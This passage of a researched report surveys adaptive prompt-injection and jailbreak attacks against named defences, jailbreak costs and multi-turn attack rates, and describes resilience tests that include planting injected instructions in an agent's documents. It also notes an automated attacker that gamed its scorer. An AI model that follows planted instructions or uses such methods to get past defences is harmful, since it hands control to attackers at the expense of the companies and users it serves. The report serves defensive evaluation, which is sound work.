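- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls.

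All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, scored them by trying them on the defended system, selected the most promising, and updated its method before proposing more. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop.

The gradient attacker uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to replace. This works much less reliably on text than on images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. The team used it only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It got five tries per session, saw the target's answer and a score after each, and learned from 32 sessions per example. The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier candidates, while another model graded the results from 1 to 10. This attacker could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The fourth attacker was a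 crowd of more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

These are the results for the automated attackers. The "static" column also includes some weak attacks from the defences' original papers.

| Defence | Family | What the attacker had to achieve | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Hijack an agent | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Hijack an agent | 21% | 95% |
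| RPO | Prompting | Get a harmful answer | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Get a harmful answer | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Force a set phrase | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Hijack an agent | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Hijack an agent | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | Hijack an agent | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Hijack an agent | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Hijack an agent | 0% | 90% |
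| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Switch the model's task | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Hijack an agent | 0% | 89% |

Model Armor's 0% is probably an error, since the paper's detailed results give 28% for the same filter with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Static tests were more misleading for some defences than for others. Static attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time with no defence, 28% with spotlighting and 26% with Prompt Guard, so it was already clear that these two defences hardly helped. The static results were most misleading for defences such as MELON and PIGuard, which seemed to stop every attack. In one test of MELON, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked. When the researchers gave it that information, it found texts that appeared harmless in MELON's second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

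Later studies found the same pattern. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small open model, although static attacks rarely worked. *PIArena* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks were more successful against nearly all the defences it covers.

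Checks outside the model have held up better. Nasr and colleagues left designs like CaMeL out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. It reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while ordinary code that checked the answers let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attacker tried to extract planted secrets, which is probably a favourable case for such code because the developer knows exactly what to look for. A biased supplier recommendation would be much harder to recognise.

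### Why these rates don't rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that PIGuard is the best defence and Circuit Breakers the worst. They followed each defence's original test where they could and picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Forcing StruQ to print a phrase is a different task from getting a harmful answer past Circuit Breakers, so the two scores of 100% are barely comparable.

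Even in the agent tests, the attack success rate doesn't measure how much a defence interferes with normal work. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its normal tasks, down from 74%, which is a large loss for a company. PIGuard also raised the median number of queries the search attacker needed to succeed from 13 to 46, enough to be a real obstacle for some attackers.

The rates also can't be compared with the 0.5% to 8.5% from Gray Swan's competition, which are the shares of single attempts that succeeded. In the search test, a scenario counts as broken if any one of up to 800 queries succeeds.

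### People and automated attackers

Human red-teamers still had an advantage in 2025. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the search attacker on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison overstates the human advantage, because many people attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

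The average success rate across everyone in a competition is a poor measure of a defence, since participants range from experts to people who submit the same text repeatedly. In one challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prompt Guard filter, compared with 9.3% in a challenge without it. This is probably because different people took part in the two challenges, or because participants had learned from the first, rather than because the filter made the model easier to attack.

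Competitions are most useful for discovering new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-month contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. In the later Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. A company could give its testers strategies like these as starting points.

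By autumn 2026, the attacks people had written for Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether this meant developers had solved the problem. They used teams of AI agents as the attacker. Each team started with a different strategy, and the agents shared notes and saw each other's best attempts. In 100 invented scenarios, the agents attacked four versions of Gemini and several models with downloadable weights.

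The attackers still succeeded against even the most robust models, and every target was less resistant when the researchers used a more capable attacking model. The team works at Google DeepMind, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate Gemini's weaknesses.

The test was harder on the models than real use in two ways. The researchers switched off Gemini's outside protections, and they gave the attacker a random, usually harmless goal, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring task. Harmless goals make the test harder because a model that would refuse an instruction it recognises as theft might still carry out a harmless one. Kurakin's team chose them to measure whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source. They also argue that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful action.

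For companies, it may matter more that Kurakin and colleagues could find only one adaptive attacker with publicly available code, Siren, and that it rarely succeeded even against older models. A company that runs Siren and finds no weaknesses has therefore learned very little about how well its model resists adaptive attacks.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can also adapt within a conversation, by rephrasing a refused request or approaching it gradually. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with both kinds of attack for Cisco. They used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversations of several turns. These are some of the success rates:

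| Model | Single prompt | Several turns | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The negative differences probably arise because the two tests used different attacks. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after one, so the same attacker should do at least as well when allowed more. Cisco deliberately included single prompts with high success rates, and some of them may work especially well on Nova. The differences therefore don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, but they do show that a buyer who relied on single prompts would rank the models quite differently from one who relied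 on longer conversations.

Settings mattered as well. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%.

Cisco sells AI defences, so it benefits when models look unsafe without them. Conley and Chang acknowledge that the tests covered bare models, not products with system prompts and filters. They relied on Cisco's existing judgments of which attacks had succeeded, without rechecking them.

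### The price of a jailbreak

A success rate doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, instead measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many harmful requests. Over six months, that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The institute still broke every system it tested, but the extra time will deter many more people from trying.

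The nonprofit research group FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. For the group's *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, such as role-play and encodings. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. The requests concerned cyberattacks and four kinds of weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive). A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five areas.

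| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The cost depends roughly on three quantities:

cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

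Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in 50 works. FAR.AI's calculation uses 103 attempts to confirm that a combination is reliable, so finding one that works by testing each combination fully would cost an average of 0.05 × 50 × 103 = $257.50. A sensible attacker would first try each combination 8 times and drop the obvious failures. If a tenth of the combinations pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, and the cost falls to about $44.

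The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber category at $24. A more careful calculation by Timm and colleagues, which counts near-copies of the same trick as only partial discoveries, gives $206. Both calculations rank the models in the same order. FAR.AI's announcement also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for it in biology.

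The $14,200 is a lower limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. The limit depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model, and Grok's figure in biology is the same. A test ten times larger that also found nothing would raise the limit about tenfold.

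FAR.AI's attacks were also static, meaning that its software combined known techniques but never revised a jailbreak after seeing a model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run at this scale. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. The results are therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak in July 2026, but much weaker evidence that the other two models would resist a determined expert.

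### Whether to plan for an unlimited attacker

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it lasts. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in a day. In an October 2025 post about OpenAI's Atlas browser, Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will find any gap that remains. A skilled group can also find an attack and sell it to many unskilled criminals, and finding attacks gets easier as attacking models improve.

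The attacks that researchers have found on the web are mostly crude, and few companies can prepare for every possible attacker. Assuming that attackers have unlimited resources also doesn't help a company choose a product, because almost every defence then counts as broken. A filter that makes an attacker send 46 invoices instead of 13 has some value if staff might notice the attack within the first 20.

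The laboratory attackers also had information that a thief may not have. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their software received each filter's verdict and confidence score, while a thief emailing the manufacturer usually learns only whether the money arrived. This limit is less reassuring for a widely sold assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the attacker can practise on their own copy.

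The manufacturer should assume an attacker with an unlimited budget when it designs its payment limits, because the limits have to work even after an attacker has deceived the model. When it chooses models and filters, assuming a realistic budget is more informative. If a working attack costs $3,000 to find and the payment limits cap the theft at $2,000, the attack loses money unless the thief can reuse it on another company.

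### A test the company can run

The manufacturer should start with a threat model for each attacker it worries about, such as an outsider who can only send invoices. The testers can use the same isolated copy of the system and keep the same records as in the static test. CAISI recommends reporting each harmful goal separately, because an average can hide the difference between sending a harmless email and running a malicious program.

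The testing budget should reflect what a successful attack is worth to the attacker. The search attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot from one search to the next, so several short searches are probably better than one long one. With 30 scenarios, three searches per scenario and 200 queries per search, the assistant would run 18,000 times. At an assumed 5 cents per run, that would cost $900. The company should also pay for a week of a skilled tester's time, because a person may find attacks that an automated attacker misses.

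The testers should know the system prompt, the filters and the payment rules. Narisetty and colleagues propose the same for testing defences that control an agent's actions. If the company can afford it, a second team should start with only what an outsider could learn. If the second team does much worse, the system's security depends partly on secrecy, and an employee or a leaked document could remove that protection.

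The company should write down the stopping rule before the test starts, or a team with a deadline may stop as soon as the results look good. A reasonable rule is to end work on a scenario after the first confirmed success or when its budget runs out. A person should read every apparent success, because automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring. One automated attacker in Nasr's study raised its score by repeating a phrase many times.

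The testers should then try each successful attack several times on held-back invoices, since the same text can fail once and work later. When CAISI ran a set of attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If no attack works, the report should state how much testing was done, such as "no success in 18,000 runs and 40 hours", and not call the assistant secure. It should also state how often the assistant asked staff for approval.

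After fixing a weakness, the company should have the testers design new attacks against the repaired system as well as replay the old one. After any other change to the model or the system around it, the testers should first replay saved attacks, a quick way to see whether old weaknesses have returned, and then run a new adaptive round with the same budget.

Conley and Chang suggest holding a release if the success rate for one of the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than 3 percentage points. That threshold suits their 2,006 prompts per model but is too strict for a small test. With 300 invoices and a success rate of about 10%, two runs can easily differ by almost 5 points by chance. The manufacturer should use more invoices or investigate rises this small by reading the new failures.

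## Testing resilience after an attack succeeds

In the adaptive test, the manufacturer's testers stop working on a scenario once they have a confirmed success. A resilience test starts from the assumption that an attacker has already deceived the agent, and the testers measure how much harm follows and how long the company takes to recover.

The test result goes out of date when the organization adds a tool, changes a permission or loses the only engineer who understands the backups. A new kind of injection doesn't affect it, because the test doesn't depend on how the attacker got in.

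### What to measure

| Measure | What the testers count |
|---|---|
| Reachable harm | The worst a deceived agent could do with its current tools and permissions |
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until a person or an automatic control recognises it as a problem |
| Time to contain | From detection until the agent can do no further harm |
| Time to restore | From containment until the service works normally and has passed its tests |
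| Data lost | Good records that the attack or the recovery destroyed, plus a separate count of leaked ones |
| Repeat success | The share of attempts that still work when testers repeat the attack, or a variant, after the repair |

Testers have to record when each time measurement starts and stops. In the LiteLLM attack, the malware was available for 79 minutes before PyPI received its first report, and for another 73 before PyPI quarantined the package. A company that measured from the first report could truthfully claim a response time of 73 minutes, less than half of the full 152 minutes.

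*How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026) proposes a similar list for company boards and adds the percentage of critical agents with a tested fallback. Leach is chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, and the backup company Rubrik contributed to the article. The article distinguishes restoring a service from restoring trust in it, and doesn't count a system as recovered until somebody has checked its behaviour. This rule is sensible because an agent can come back online quickly with the attacker's note still in its memory and continue to leak prices.

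### Adding up lost service

Engineers who study disasters have a way to combine the depth and length of a disruption. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues, who were working on how communities recover from earthquakes, proposed measuring the area between normal and actual performance over time:

loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from the start of the disruption to full recovery

Q(t) is performance at time t, as a percentage of normal. The result is in percent-hours, and 100 percent-hours equal one hour of complete outage.

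Suppose the manufacturer has two plans for a deceived procurement agent. In plan A, it switches the agent off. Staff place 40% of the normal orders for 6 hours, then the agent returns to full service at a steady rate over 4 more hours. The loss is a rectangle plus a triangle:

60 × 6 + ½ × 60 × 4 = 360 + 120 = 480 percent-hours

In plan B, the agent keeps drafting orders but a buyer has to check each one. This keeps performance at 70% for 20 hours, after which normal service resumes at once:

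30 × 20 = 600 percent-hours

The company loses less under plan A, even though that plan's worst moment is much worse. If the company normally places 200 orders a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, the losses equal 40 orders under plan A and 50 under plan B.

The total doesn't show whether performance fell below the minimum the company needs. If the factory needs at least half its orders to keep running, plan A keeps it below that level for 6 hours and 40 minutes, while plan B never does. The company should report the lowest performance and the time spent below the minimum alongside the total.

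A bigger problem is that this measure misses leaked data, which can't be recovered by restoring service. The procurement agent placed every order on time during the two days it was copying price comparisons to an outsider, so its measured performance stayed at 100%. Measured loss began only when the company noticed the leak and switched the agent off. A company that never noticed would record a loss of zero.

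Leaks need a separate count that never goes down. If the agent makes 100 price comparisons a day, a two-day leak exposes 200 of them, whereas detecting it within an hour would have limited the exposure to about four. Restoring service faster afterwards doesn't reduce the number exposed. Stolen money needs a similar count, minus whatever the bank recovers.

### Planting a harmless instruction

To measure detection, the testers can make the agent do something that looks like an attack but does no damage. They should do this on the live system, because nobody is watching the isolated copy.

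1. Choose an action that a real attacker would want, such as emailing a price list to an outsider. Use an invented list and an outside address that the company owns, and put a unique code in the text.
2. Tell one or two managers who can stop the test, but not the people who monitor the agent.
3. Plant the instruction in a document the agent will read.
4. Record when the agent acts, when any alert goes off, and when a person recognises the problem.
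5. Remove the instruction and search for the code in the agent's memory, logs and document index.

If the model ignores the instruction, the testers have measured resistance again. They should then write the note directly into the agent's memory or trigger the email themselves, so there is something to detect.

An alert that nobody reads shouldn't count as detection, and testers shouldn't average detection times over only the actions that somebody noticed. If staff notice six out of ten planted actions after an average of three hours and never notice the other four, "three hours to detect" is misleading. It would be better to report that staff noticed six out of ten within a day. Even noticing all ten would be limited evidence, since the true share of missed actions could still be as high as 26%.

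A bank can test its fraud detector in a similar way by imitating a known fraud with marked payments between its own accounts. It can deliberately let the payments through so that there is something to find, then measure how long its analysts take to notice them.

### Giving the attacker the agent's permissions

Reachable harm is easiest to measure without the model. In the isolated copy, a tester takes the agent's place, with only its tools, keys and network connections, and tries to do as much damage as possible in a day. The result shows how much damage the agent's permissions allow, regardless of how well the model resists attacks.

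The tester should try to exceed the limits, not just read them in a policy. If the procurement agent can spend $5,000 per order and $20,000 per day, the tester should place four orders at the maximum and see whether the ordering system rejects a fifth. The tester should also look for harmful combinations of tools, such as using one to read a rival's quote and another to put it in the comment field of an order.

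Someone then triggers the kill switch while the tester is still working. The time to contain ends with the last harmful action that succeeds, which may be well after the switch is triggered. Several security chiefs told Leach that testing a kill switch had revealed AI services that couldn't stop immediately and had to be isolated in stages. Afterwards, the tester should try every old key, including those held by connectors and other agents.

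The company can then use its measured response time to calculate how much money a deceived agent could steal under the daily limit. Halving either the limit or the response time would reduce that sum by the same amount, but only a faster response would also reduce leaks.

### Restoring a poisoned document store

Many companies test a backup by checking that the files are restored. For an AI agent, they also have to check that restoring the backup doesn't bring back the attacker's text.

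1. In the isolated copy, plant a document that gives an invented bank account for a real supplier.
2. Let the agent work for several days, and log every summary, memory note and draft order that uses the account.
3. Tell the recovery team only that a payment has gone to the wrong place.
4. Time the team until it declares the system clean.
5. Search for the account number, then ask the agent questions that would bring it up if any copy remained.

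Some of those questions should be indirect. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep records between tasks, describes deleted facts surviving in summaries, embeddings and saved prompts. Some of these facts came back when a question used another name for the subject or required several steps of reasoning.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends judging a rollback by everything derived from the bad record as well as the record itself. However, its measure counts only the derived items that somebody has discovered. If the false account spread to 40 places and the team found and repaired 25, the team would score 100%. It would also score 100% if it had found fewer and repaired them all. In a planted test, the team can count all 40 places from the log in step 2, so the score is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%.

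Backups also need testing. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) describes restoring an agent's files after eight attacks. Ordinary backups were enough when an attack only corrupted files. When the attack also destroyed the backups the agent could reach, only backups in protected storage survived, and restoring from them worked in all eight cases. The manufacturer's tester should therefore try to delete the backups with the agent's own keys.

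Each successful restoration also erased the one legitimate change the researchers had made since the backup. In normal use, sessions changed an average of 0.15 to 2.09 of the agent's own files or settings, depending on the workload. At the higher rate, restoring a backup from ten sessions ago could undo about 21 changes, or fewer if several sessions changed the same file.

Restoring everything correctly can still leave the agent unsafe. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested five systems that save an agent's progress and resume from it after an interruption. Recovery failures were common across 1,735 runs, partly because the systems outside the agent had not returned to the same earlier state. Ding and colleagues explain that a restored agent may word a payment request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as new and pays twice. The agent may also reuse an approval it had already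 used up.

To test for this, the manufacturer can cut the agent's connection after the ordering system accepts an order but before the confirmation arrives, then restore the agent and count the orders. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the two likely outcomes. An agent that simply retries creates a duplicate order, while one that waits for evidence from the ordering system can avoid it.

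### Switching to the fallback

The 40% and 70% in the two plans are guesses until the manufacturer tests them. It should switch the agent off for a full shift, on a day it chooses, and measure how much work the staff and the fixed ordering rules can handle. It should keep measuring until the staff have cleared the backlog, because under plan A, 30 of the 50 orders due in the first six hours would still be waiting when the agent started to return.

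The test can also reveal hidden dependence on the agent. For example, the fixed rules might rely on a price catalogue that the agent updates every morning. The first goal listed for "AI Interrupted", an exercise in GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series*, is to find where a business depends on AI.

A bank should be careful about switching off a fraud detector, since criminals may notice that it is off. It could instead run the old model on copies of live payments and compare its decisions with the current model's, then rehearse the actual switch during a quiet hour.

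### Table-top exercises

In a table-top exercise, the people who would handle a real incident talk through a fictional one while an organiser gradually reveals new facts. The exercise is cheap, carries no risk to the live system, and works well for questions about authority, such as who may switch off the procurement agent at two in the morning and who tells the suppliers about leaked prices.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two tabletop exercises on AI incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second tested a draft playbook for sharing information with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A company can test its own response plan in the same way.

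The key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 recommend drills and severity scores. But National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that their main definition covers agents that misbehave without instructions from anyone, so it excludes actions caused by prompt injection. A company that took all its drill scenarios from that definition would never rehearse the attack on its procurement agent.

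Table-top exercises provide almost no evidence about recovery times, because participants describe the steps without carrying them out. Someone can say "we revoke the keys" in three seconds, but in a real drill the team might discover that nobody knows where one of the keys is. The company should run real drills of the steps that sounded easiest at the table.

### Whether the next attack works

The last measure is how well a repair protects against the next version of an attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They proposed that a provider might accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block each new kind quickly.

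The experiment used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each with an input filter. The defender saw one or a few successful examples of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per kind, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defender used these to improve the filter. The final test used new attacks of the same kinds, plus variants the defender hadn't seen. For example, if the known jailbreak hid a request in a Caesar cipher, the variant used Morse code.

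Fine-tuning the filter on the imitations worked best of the five methods. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack and more than 15 for the variants. If a jailbreak and its variant had each worked half the time, they would then work about 0.2% and 3% of the time. Text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the variants, the same weakness as a patch that blocks only the wording of one dishonest offer.

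The improved filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. The increase would probably be larger for harmless requests from other sources, because the fine-tuning data included harmless requests from the same collection that the researchers used to test refusals.

*Rapid Response* is now mainly of historical interest because its targets were older models such as GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues also left out the slowest part of a real response by assuming that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. They measured how few examples the defender needed, not how many hours the repair took.

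*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it took to repair a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. An automated system takes at least 30 examples of a new threat, writes about 4,000 training examples, retrains the filter and checks that it still handles older threats. A repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The paper describes this as roughly a fifth of the time, but that holds only against the slowest manual repairs.

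Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by itself. It failed on an attack in a language for which the models had too little data. The repairs fixed false alarms as well as misses:

| New threat | Harmful cases caught, before and after | Harmless cases blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

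Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, but they used real customer traffic and released their test sets. They measure the 16-hour repair time from when staff begin confirming a threat. If an attack appears once a day, collecting 30 examples takes a month, much longer than the repair itself. Requiring human confirmation also slows the process, but Ming and colleagues keep it because it makes the system harder for attackers to poison.

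Detection can fail completely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when an input looks unlike its training data. When Ming's team tested the filter on their six new threats, it detected no examples of two kinds of misinformation because the text looked ordinary.

Both *Rapid Response* and the Sangfor study tested the repaired filters on fixed sets of attacks. An attacker who adapts to the repair would probably do better. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive jailbreak method succeeded 50% of the time with no filter and 39.9% of the time against Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter. These studies also cover only filters against jailbreaks, so they don't show how well a company's repairs to an agent's memory or permissions would hold.

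### Benchmarks of recovery

There is little published evidence on how well AI systems recover from attacks. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found only 27 that offered any way to roll back an agent's state. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much data it lost or what resources it required. The researchers also found no shared benchmark for recovery, so they propose one, AOEP-v0, which is still a pilot. It tests whether an agent changes, deletes and restores its records correctly, as well as whether it answers questions correctly.

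Some narrower tests have appeared since that survey came out in June 2026, including the two on backups and interrupted agents. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that make an agent waste its resources, for example by trapping it in a loop of failed tool calls. The defence reserves a fixed budget for recovery. Agents with this budget completed 55% to 64% of their tasks, depending on the type of attack, compared with 21% to 31% without it, and they used less than 40% of the budget. The test measures lost service well, but it wouldn't detect an attack that quietly steals data.

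Other papers use "recovery" to mean finding a safe way to finish a task after a defence has blocked a dangerous step. In an example from *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a database agent that can't complete an access check switches to a restricted, read-only view of the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that this kind of recovery raised the usefulness of agents by 16 points on one benchmark without letting more attacks through. The result shows that agents can resist attacks with less loss of usefulness, but it doesn't measure how well they repair the damage after an attack succeeds.

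Surveys mostly measure confidence. In a survey by Cohesity, 56% of organisations said they were not well prepared to detect or contain unintended actions by agents and automated workflows, and 58% were not very confident that they could verify their models and data after an attack (Help Net Security, *Cohesity adds recovery capabilities for AI agents and the data they manage*, 2026). Cohesity announced the results together with a product that restores agents' memory and settings. The figures are plausible, but they are self-reported and not based on timed recoveries.

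### The Cloud Security Alliance's score

The Cloud Security Alliance paper that divided AI resilience into resistance, resilience and plasticity also suggested a way to score them. Spleiss gives the example 16:5-8-3, in which resistance scores 5, resilience 8 and plasticity 3, for a total of 16. The paper describes the score as running from 0 to 10, which must apply to each part, since the example's total is above 10.

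The sum adds unlike quantities. Resistance depends on how often attacks succeed, resilience on how long recovery takes, and plasticity on whether the system changes for better or worse afterwards. Scores of 5-8-3 and 8-5-3 both total 16, but 8-5-3 is almost certainly better for a company that holds medical records, because a fast recovery doesn't make leaked records private again. 5-8-3 could be better for a company whose worst risk is a few hours without a chatbot.

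Publishing the three parts next to the total helps because readers can look at the parts and ignore the total. But the paper specifies no test for any of the parts. It leaves open which attacks to use and whether a five-hour recovery should score an 8 or a 3, so two honest assessors could give the same system very different scores.

A year later, *When AI Breaks Bad* (Rempe, 2025), an article written for the alliance, applied the three parts to four well-known failures, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay and an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. The article described what each system lacked but did not score them. Only Tay's failure involved a deliberate attack.

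The manufacturer would learn more from the raw results, because each one shows something that somebody can fix. It could report, for example, that staff noticed seven of ten planted actions within a day, that stopping the agent took 40 minutes, that the recovery team removed 25 of 40 traces of a false document, and that two of 20 new variants of the attack still worked after the repair.

On 3 August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched an AI Resilience Center of Excellence, with Rubrik as its lead founding partner. The centre describes itself as vendor-neutral, but Rubrik sells software for undoing agents' mistakes, so Rubrik benefits if companies spend more on recovery. The centre promised a reference architecture for recoverable agents, board briefings, table-top exercise kits, and guidance with metrics.

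By early October, the centre hadn't listed any of these as finished. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Resilience Center of Excellence* page called the project "a launch, not a finished catalog" and presented them all as priorities still to be worked on. The most concrete measures connected with the project are in Leach's article, which came out six days before the launch and sets no targets or test procedures.

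The centre may have trouble defining AI resilience. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reported in September that more than 50 experts couldn't entirely agree on the term's meaning. Backup specialists mostly meant restoring what an agent had damaged, while infrastructure teams meant not depending on a single model. If the centre published just a standard rule for when to start and stop each clock, companies could compare their recovery times without first agreeing on a definition.
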